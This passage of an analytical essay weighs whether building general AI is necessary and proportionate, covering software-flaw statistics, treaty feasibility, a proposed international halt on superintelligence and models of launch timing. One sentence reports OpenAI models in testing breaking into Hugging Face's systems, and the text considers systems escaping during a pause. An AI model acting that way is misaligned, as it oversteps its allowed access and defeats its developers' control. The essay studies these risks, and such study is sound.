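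*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. Defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each, they would have only a 59% chance of stopping all five. This is a serious problem in a world where terrorists have advanced AI. But general AI might also fail to stop some of these weapons, and it would add a danger of its own.

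### Software security in 2026

Finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. People had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Some defenders have kept up better than others. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to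 the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% were fixed, though the list may not include every repair.

Finding flaws faster can leave defenders with more than they can fix. Suppose they used to find 100 flaws a month and could fix 200. If AI lets them find 1,000 a month but they can still fix only 200, they will have 9,600 known, unrepaired flaws after a year. Attackers with equally good AI could find many of the same flaws.

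A software fix protects nobody until users install it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical infrastructure can go years or decades without these fixes. This can happen because operators can't switch the machines off, other equipment works only with the old version, or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has so far stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic, but the total number of flaws has doubled. That means about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The increase could be temporary, and software could end up safer than before once old mistakes are cleared out. How long that takes depends mainly on how quickly people can repair programs and install the repairs, so a funder who wanted to put defence ahead of attack should probably pay for this work instead of the search for more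 flaws. More capable AI could write and test repairs faster, but it would not make a hospital willing to switch off its equipment to install them.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect this kind of delay to be common. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They urge institutional reform and regard societal resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

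Resilience offers partial protection against unforeseen dangers because it does not depend on predicting which technology will cause harm. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, a power cut or something nobody has thought of. But a society can recover only if enough people survive and still control its institutions, so resilience does much more to limit ordinary disasters than to undo an AI takeover.

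## Does a safer alternative count if nobody is likely to adopt it?

Many of the safer alternatives to general AI need governments to act, and governments often don't. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 nuclear survey gave the proposed crisis network for national leaders only a 15% chance of adoption. A developer could argue that the network isn't a real alternative because it can't protect anyone unless it is built, and that risky AI is therefore necessary. A critic could reply that AI companies could use their money and influence to help get the network built.

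Both can accept the 15% figure, but they disagree about whether a developer may treat other people's choices as fixed.

### Whose options count?

Linda Eggert's *Necessity and Other-Defence* (2024) asks what necessity requires when several people could stop the same attack. Suppose X could stop an attacker by inflicting ten or five units of harm on her, while Y could stop her by inflicting three or four. On the agent-centred view of necessity, each person only has to choose the least harmful of their own options, so X may inflict five units and Y may inflict three. This view does not settle which of them should act. The target-centred view, which Eggert defends, compares everyone's options together, so nobody may inflict more than three units, and X has to stand aside if Y is going to act.

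Eggert argues that defensive harm is justified only to stop a threat, not to punish, so it should not matter who has the mildest means of stopping it. She extends this to harm to bystanders. If one bystander would lose two toes if X acted, and a different bystander would lose only one if Y did, Y should act rather than X.

The agent-centred view is much easier for an AI company to satisfy. The company would have to compare general AI only with things it could do itself, such as building narrow AI or paying for air filters. The target-centred view also counts arms control and compulsory DNA screening as alternatives, because they would help prevent the same wars and pandemics.

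However, Eggert accepts that people often don't know what others will do. Suppose a victim can save himself only by killing his attacker, but there is a 90% chance that a rescuer will stop her by injuring her slightly. Even if the rescuer is in fact about to step in, the victim may be justified in killing the attacker, given the evidence he has.

How much risk a person has to accept depends on what might happen to him and to others. In one of Eggert's cases, a runaway trolley will kill a man unless a rescuer stops it or the man diverts it onto a track where it will break a bystander's leg. The rescuer will probably stop it in time, but the man is still allowed to divert it. If the trolley would only break the man's legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he might have to wait for the rescuer, because he could recover and receive compensation.

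Neither case is much like building general AI. People might die if we wait for governments, which favours acting now, but acting could also kill bystanders. The man on the tracks is allowed to act because he would impose a much smaller harm than the one he faces, but a developer who risks extinction can't make that claim.

Eggert adds that people may have to try to change what others will do, unless this would be an unreasonable burden. Suppose country A could stop a rogue state only by a military attack that would kill many innocent people, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to act, A's attack may be unnecessary, even though A has no other effective option on its own. Similarly, a company that expects treaties to fail should be able to say what it has done to help them succeed.

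### What people could do and what they would do

Philosophers have a related dispute about how far people should take their own failings into account when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will find a worse reviewer and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to review the paper, but she would not do it if she agreed to.

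Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do. Actualists think she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view that separates moral from practical advice. The practical advice might be to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later, but the act would still be wrong.

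This dispute is about a person's own future acts, so it doesn't settle how a company should treat the choices of governments. It applies more directly to a company that plans to keep building more capable models and to stop if they become dangerous. A possibilist could approve of this plan because the company could stop, while an actualist would want to know whether it would stop with competitors close behind and investors to pay. Developers who reject treaties because governments won't cooperate are reasoning like actualists, so they should also judge their own promises by what they are likely to do.

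### Unlikely is different from impossible

People who call a treaty infeasible may mean that it can't happen or only that it probably won't. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish these two meanings in *Political Feasibility*. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make something impossible. Soft constraints, such as institutions, culture and money, only make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them.

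*Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes two tests of feasibility. The first is that an outcome is feasible only if bringing it about would not break a hard constraint. The second is that one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more likely to happen when the relevant person or group tries to bring it about. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) explains that other people's unwillingness is a soft constraint, but one's own is not a constraint. An American senator therefore can't call a healthcare bill infeasible just because they don't want to vote for it or might lose their seat if they did.

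Feasibility also depends on who is trying. Silva's senator only has to cast a vote, while a small group of volunteers might have to campaign for years. An agreement to limit AI is more feasible for an American president than for the head of one company. A president can't leave the agreement out of the comparison just because they oppose it.

The 15% forecast for the crisis network includes the chance that nobody tries very hard, so it understates the network's chances if people made a serious effort. The same experts thought a $500 million campaign would raise the forecast to 25%.

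Hamlin complains that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account depends heavily on what counts as "trying". This seems right, since it is unclear whether a company that gives one speech in favour of a treaty has tried. He also points out that several things can each be feasible alone but not together. Critics who propose arms control, pandemic defences and limits on AI have to show that governments have enough money, diplomats and attention for all of them.

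### How much an unlikely alternative is worth

A safer alternative with a 15% chance of adoption should count for something, but for less than if governments had already adopted it. In the invented figures from earlier sections, existential risk starts at 10%. General AI averts 6 percentage points of that risk and adds 3, leaving 7%. A package of safer measures averts 4 points and adds 0.2, leaving 6.2%.

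Suppose it takes five years to find out whether governments will adopt the package. If protection builds up evenly over a century, waiting five years loses 5% of it, which is 0.3 percentage points for general AI and 0.2 for the package. The table gives the expected total risk of two policies, compared with 7% for building general AI now.

| Chance that governments adopt the package | Rely on the package, never build | Try for five years, build if it fails |
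|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 6.8% | 6.5% |

A developer who has to make a single, final choice should rely on the package only if it has at least an 83% chance of adoption. A developer who can try the package first and build later needs only a 33% chance. If the harm that developers impose counts one and a half times as much as the harm they fail to prevent (*w* = 1.5), a 13% chance is enough.

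These results depend on the developer being able to wait. If a rival would build general AI within a year, trying the safer alternative first would achieve much less. Even so, people who say the alternatives are unlikely usually leave out the option in the last column, which makes an unlikely alternative much more valuable.

The forecast also needs checking, because a company that predicts no treaty will happen has a financial interest in being right and some power to make the prediction come true. Suppose five companies would each support limits if they expected the other four to do the same. If all five announce that limits are unrealistic, each will have good evidence that the others won't support them. None of them will then support limits, and their forecasts will come true only because they made them.

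### Necessity that someone helped to create

Several areas of law and ethics deal with people who say they had no choice after they helped remove the better options. Their conclusions differ, which matters for AI companies that say a race forces them to continue.

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility lets a state plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach also must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. A state that contributed substantially to the situation loses the excuse. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not plead necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, because its own acts or omissions had helped bring about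 the situation. States with a valid excuse may still have to pay for the losses they cause.

The Model Penal Code, a set of proposed criminal laws for American states, is more forgiving. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* explains that section 3.02 permits conduct that someone believes necessary to avoid a greater evil than the one the law is meant to prevent. A person who carelessly created the emergency loses only part of this defence. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §703-302*, which explains Hawaii's version, says the person can't use it against charges that require only recklessness or negligence.

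Suppose a man carelessly starts a wildfire, then burns a neighbour's field to stop it reaching a town, and a farm worker dies in the second fire. He could plead necessity if prosecutors charged him with deliberately destroying the crops, but not if they charged him with negligent homicide. (This is a model rather than the usual rule. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence.)

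Public-health ethics may be more forgiving still. Maxwell Smith argues in *Cause for coercion* that a government's past neglect doesn't automatically rule out coercion. Suppose a hospital could have controlled a virus with better ventilation, masks and vaccination, but did none of this, and banning visitors is now the only measure that would work in time. If the hospital's past failures ruled out a ban, patients would suffer for a mistake they didn't make. Smith even suggests that authorities may have a stronger duty to protect people they have endangered. But they remain accountable for the neglect and for the coercion it led to.

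Smith considers an objection from Daniel Schwartz's *Necessity Historically Considered* (2020), which holds that the necessity condition applies from the moment there is good reason to expect an attack. Someone who foresees an attack and destroys their own escape route has already violated the condition. Schwartz still would not blame them for shooting when their life is at risk. On this view, a person can violate the condition even when they have no better option left.

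These rules count against a company that says it must build general AI because of a race it helped start. They don't count against using AI to fight pandemics or prevent nuclear war, since AI companies did not create viruses or nuclear weapons. Under a rule like Article 25, the leading companies would lose the excuse of the race, while a small company that joined late might call its contribution incidental. Under a rule like the Model Penal Code's, a leading company might justify its decision to continue but would still have to answer for any recklessness in joining. Smith's argument would let it continue if this really protected the public. He also offers a useful test of sincerity, which is that the strongest opponents of coercion should be the strongest supporters of the early measures that make it avoidable. By the same reasoning, a company that regrets the race should be among the strongest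 supporters of limits on it.

Schwartz's view depends on when the danger became foreseeable, and some developers could foresee it early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a February 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI that December, called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

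### If others will build it anyway

Scher and colleagues also report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. This may be true of any single company. But if others would build general AI anyway, they would also deliver most of its benefits, such as cures. A company that disregards the risk because it would exist anyway can therefore take credit only for the benefits that depend on its own participation.

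A careful company might still reduce the risk by joining the race. Suppose its rivals would build general AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while it could do so with a 5% risk. If joining gives it a 30% chance of getting there first, the average risk falls to 8.5%. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, raising each company's risk by a fifth, the average becomes 10.2%, which is worse than if it had stayed out.

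The company might reply that its rivals are to blame for their own haste. Eggert discusses a man who can stop a villain from cutting off his arms, but if he does, the villain's friends will cut off the arms of five other people. She thinks the friends' crime should count for little, if anything, against his right to defend himself. She may be right about him, but her reasoning is much harder to accept for a company that chose to enter the contest, when the predictable result is a greater chance of killing everyone.

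In the United States, this argument is most often about rivalry with China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop general AI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who race because they expect China to do so may cause the race they fear. China's intentions could change, however, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That risk is a good reason to want an agreement that binds both countries, but it does not show that such an agreement is impossible.

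### A proposed halt and its weak points

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from building superintelligence until people could do so safely, which might take decades. The halt would also cover general AI that could automate AI research.

The agreement would mainly limit the computation used to train models. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is a thousandth of the cap Anthony Aguirre proposed. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

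Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors. The agreement would also ban research on better general AI methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Members could impose sanctions on countries that built superintelligence anyway, and could go further if sanctions failed.

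Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. It would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement openly might make dangerous progress before others could stop it. A secret project might escape detection. If leaders suspected one, they might abandon the agreement and race again.

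Better algorithms are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without approval. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but if the trend has held, a developer could now match it without exceeding the proposed limit of 10²⁴.

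They acknowledge that the largest obstacle is that the political will does not exist, so they propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. None of the difficulties they raise makes an agreement impossible to reach, but it might become impossible to enforce if people found a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers.

A halt's role in the necessity test is to keep AI risk low while governments use existing models, narrow AI and the other safer measures against pandemics and nuclear war. It would not prevent either by itself, and its side effects, including any risk of war over enforcement, would count against it.

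### Signs in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. This is far short of a halt, but disclosure and independent checks are the kind of early step that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain, too, seems to be waiting for others.

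American support looks doubtful. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Earlier that month he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). An agreement that reliably bound China as well would meet that condition, at least in principle.

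Public opinion might put pressure on him, but the evidence is thin. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, but a petition counts only the people who agree with it. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded. People who expect slower progress may see less need for an urgent treaty, though they could still support one.

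A global halt in the next year or two therefore looks unlikely, while an agreement on disclosure and testing seems possible. This seriously weakens any case against general AI that relies on a halt. The difficulty of getting countries to agree matters less for measures that one country can adopt alone, such as cleaner air or wider DNA screening.

### Is the risky option feasible?

The same standard applies to general AI. It could fail to protect everyone because its makers don't make it safe, because the people who control it don't use it for everyone's benefit, or because governments don't act on its advice, as they would often need to.

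In the invented figures, the 3 points of risk that general AI adds already include the chance that the technology is unsafe. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that its owners use it mainly to protect people and, if they do, a 60% chance that governments cooperate. If general AI averts risk only when both happen, it averts an average of 2.9 points (6 × 0.8 × 0.6) instead of 6. It would then add slightly more risk than it removes, and would fail the proportionality test even before it is compared with a treaty.

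The first step may even face a hard constraint. Countries have signed many treaties and can sign another, but nobody has shown that current methods can produce a superintelligence that people can trust. Some companies hope that AI will help solve this problem. Scher and colleagues object that early general AI might be too weak to solve it or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that companies have not published detailed plans. They also expect that if someone did align the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Trusting those people to share its benefits takes a lot of optimism about human cooperation.

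A defender of general AI can fairly reply that some of its benefits need very little cooperation. A company could use it to design a vaccine without waiting for rival governments to trust each other, although regulators would still have to approve the vaccine and manufacturers would have to make it. But designing a vaccine is one of the jobs that narrow AI is most likely to do well.

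## Do the benefits require general AI now rather than later?

Delay is also an alternative to building general AI now. Even if treaties, air filters and narrow AI all fall short, people could still build general AI later, when it might be safer. But waiting would leave them exposed for longer to the dangers that general AI might reduce.

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries have nuclear weapons. People run a transition risk once, when they make a change, such as launching a superintelligence. Waiting adds state risk, but it gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk.

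### A simple model of when to launch

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Suppose other dangers have a chance *h* of destroying humanity each year. Launching superintelligence would end those dangers but carries a one-off risk *a*, which safety research reduces at a yearly rate *k*. If humanity launches after *t* years, its chance of surviving is

*e*⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − *a*)

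Waiting a little longer improves this chance as long as *ka*, the risk that safety research removes, is larger than *h*(1 − *a*), the chance of losing a future that the launch would have secured. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which means

*a* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from causes other than AI at 9% over a century, or about 0.1% a year. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by about 5% of its current value each year. Humanity should then launch general AI when that risk reaches about 2%, after about 33 years. Its chance of survival would be about 95%, compared with 90% if it launched immediately.

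Lower estimates of risk don't necessarily shorten the wait. The superforecasters' figures imply a background risk of only about 0.008% a year, and they put AI's risk at 1% once general AI exists. With the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is about 37 years.

Strictly, *h* should include only the background risk that superintelligence would remove. If superintelligence would remove half of the 0.1%, humanity should wait about 46 years and launch at a risk of 1%. The same result holds if arms control and pandemic defences have already halved the background risk.

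The answer changes if we count the deaths of individuals. Someone with 40 years left on average has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Substituting that for *h* raises the launch threshold to 33%. The 10% risk is already far below that, so there is no reason to wait.

Binder concluded from this gap that spreading safety techniques could increase existential risk, if it encouraged self-interested people to launch too soon. Suppose a new technique cuts AI risk from 40% to 30%. A developer who cared only about their own survival would now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 2%.

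### Bostrom's calculations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people alive today, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Success is assumed to mean that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of 40. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

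(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is low enough. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom then allows the risk to fall over time, at a proportional rate *k* per year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*), where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (2.5%) and *m*₁ is the chance afterwards (about 0.07%). This is almost the same as Binder's formula, with individual deaths in place of extinction.

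The next table compares the two approaches. The delays for people alive today are Bostrom's. The delays for humanity's survival come from Binder's formula, with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Starting AI risk | Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
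| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 234 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 44 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who reran the model found that this was a misprint.)

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people discount future years at a rate of 3%, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it returns to zero. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, it becomes 4.4 years.

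### Move quickly, then pause?

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after general AI becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 10% in the first 16 months. Bostrom finds that launching at that point is best, because progress then becomes too slow to justify the deaths during a longer wait.

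If people could also control how quickly general AI arrived, many of the scenarios would favour hurrying to reach this productive period. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The best length for the pause again depends on the aim. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best pause in the same scenario is about 33 years instead of 16 months.

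The strategy also assumes that a system is safe as long as nobody launches it. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing. A much more capable system might escape during the pause, in which case developers would have taken most of the risk by building it.

Safety tests can help if developers act on the results. Bostrom models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and test it each time they have made it 20% safer. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years, and the average risk at launch that the system will kill everyone falls only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

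### Should only existing people count?

Bostrom says these results do not support any particular policy, partly because they leave out future generations. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere calculations. On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit predicted that people would ignore the caveats and use the surgery metaphor as a vague argument for speeding up. Bostrom conceded this was plausible, but defended studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time, and said he would not argue that the paper's perspective was the correct one.

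Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments put the interests of existing citizens far ahead of those of people who might live thousands of years from now. That seems true, but as Habryka pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

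Even modest concern for future people changes the result. The reader who found the misprint supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. But the sacrifice is unequal, because many old and sick people would die during those 11 years.

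The same reader noticed that the simplest version of Bostrom's model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as the certainty of killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, even though it would leave some survivors to have children. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone had the same chances beforehand. Bostrom's answer is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means that we cannot use the 97% figure to determine how much risk a developer may impose.

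### Could people live longer without general AI?

Bostrom's results also depend on the assumption that people will keep dying at today's rate without superintelligence. He accepts that medicine, perhaps with the help of less advanced AI, might lower that rate. If people already had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would grow from 16 months to about 6 years, or about 15 years with a lower discount rate.

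DaystarEld, another LessWrong commenter, objects that the paper works out what such a breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely it is. The main tables in effect set that chance at zero. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He also thought there was a decent chance that current methods of preserving bodies for later revival already work, though hardly anyone uses them. He gave no probability for either.

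The more likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence, the less risk is acceptable in launching it immediately. As a rough calculation, suppose existing people have a 20% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, and otherwise live another 40. Their life expectancy without it is then 312 years, so the highest acceptable risk from launching immediately falls from 97% to 78%. With a 50% chance, it falls to 49%. These limits are still very high because the calculation ignores everyone who might be born later.

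### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some involve pauses that don't work. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret projects, or an exemption for national security might shift it to the military. Badly written rules might create paperwork without reducing risk. If a pause came too early, people might see it as pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

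A pause could cause other problems even if everyone complied with it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. The authorities enforcing the pause might gain dangerous powers. A temporary pause might also become permanent, since the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades.

One commenter on Bostrom's post replied that most of the list describes failed pauses, and that a good pause would also cover chips and algorithms and end once people agreed that it was safe. But anyone who proposes a pause has to account for the chance that it fails, just as a developer has to account for the chance of an accident. The list would be more useful with probabilities, since without them it does not show that these harms are worse than the risks of continuing.

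Bostrom is most sympathetic to a pause by a leading developer, which could use its lead to take extra precautions and would have to resume when a competitor caught up. Such a pause needs no new government powers and is unlikely to become permanent. But in early 2026 he thought any lead was only a few months. That might be long enough for his four-month period of rapid progress, but not for the decades that Binder's formula suggests.

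### What economic models add

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological progress is unsafe once dangerous technology exists. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies may spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. In an earlier version (2024), they explain that acceleration also shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology.

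This argument works better for state risks than for transition risks. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that running dangerous experiments sooner does not reduce their total risk, and that rushing them can increase it.

For example, suppose a society faces a state risk of 0.1% a year for 100 years and has to carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% risk of destroying it. The total risk is about 18%. If it moves twice as fast, it faces the state risk for only 50 years. But if haste raises the risk of each experiment to 1.5%, the total is still about 18%, and any higher risk per experiment makes the faster course more dangerous.

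Critics doubt that societies would respond to danger as sensibly as these models assume. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. That leaves out rivalry between countries and companies, one of the main reasons to expect a careless launch. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the original model ties risk to consumption, although new technology probably drives the worst dangers. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that if risk is low now but would have to rise very high before it fell, stagnation might be safer than going through the peak.

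Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In his basic model, the AI is worth using as long as the growth rate divided by the risk (here 10) exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer.

In Jones's model, how long society should use the AI depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, then on one standard assumption society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. On a more cautious assumption, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones emphasises that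 the 1% and 2% figures are made up.

Longer lives are an exception to this caution. Someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption, but extra years of life are directly comparable to the years extinction would take away. Jones, like Bostrom, finds that a large reduction in death rates could justify a large existential risk. This suggests that the case for accepting high AI risk depends largely on medicine and relatively little on prosperity.

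Jones's model does not allow for AI becoming safer during a pause. Houlden's extension of it, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds this possibility. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the better choice in the extended model in some cases.

### Would waiting make AI safer?

Waiting helps only if safety improves fast enough. In Binder's model, with a 10% AI risk and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the AI risk has to fall by more than about 0.9% of its current value each year, or from 10% to about 9.9% in the first year. If we instead count individual deaths, at 2.5% a year, the AI risk has to fall at a yearly rate of more than 22%.

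Even the lower rate isn't guaranteed. The risk might rise if companies used a delay to build more powerful systems without learning to control them. Better algorithms could also let more people build dangerous systems, including people who take no precautions. And if the most useful safety research requires access to general AI, as Bostrom suggests, an early pause might achieve little. But researchers can already study quite general and autonomous models, so they don't have to rely on theory alone.

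Background risk may not stay constant either. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence could spread bioweapons or provoke a war. If background risk rose to 1% a year, Binder's threshold would be about 17%, so launching at a 10% risk would be justified. This is probably the strongest reason against a long delay, but it supports launching only if superintelligence would remove the new dangers and nothing safer could.

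Bostrom probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His model uses 2.5% because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, but most deaths occur late in life. With *k* at 5%, using 0.75% lowers the launch threshold from 32% to about 12%. The threshold would rise gradually as today's population aged, but far fewer people would die in the first few years of waiting than the model implies.

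### Does last resort mean trying other measures first?

Defenders of general AI, like defenders of a war, need good reason to expect the alternatives to fail, but they don't have to try them all first.

However, the case for trying safer measures first is especially strong when a mistake would be permanent. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of its harms are irreversible. If a society launches a dangerous superintelligence, it may never get another choice. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime, but society can usually still decide to launch later.

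Suppose governments spent five years on arms control, pandemic defences and narrow AI before deciding whether to launch general AI. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay would add about half a percentage point of existential risk. If safety research reduced AI risk by 5% a year, AI risk would fall from 10% to about 7.8%. The delay would therefore improve humanity's chance of survival even if all the safer measures failed.

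A serious objection to waiting is that about 310 million people would die during those five years at the current rate, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. But most of those deaths would come from ageing and ordinary disease, not from the wars and pandemics that general AI is supposed to prevent.
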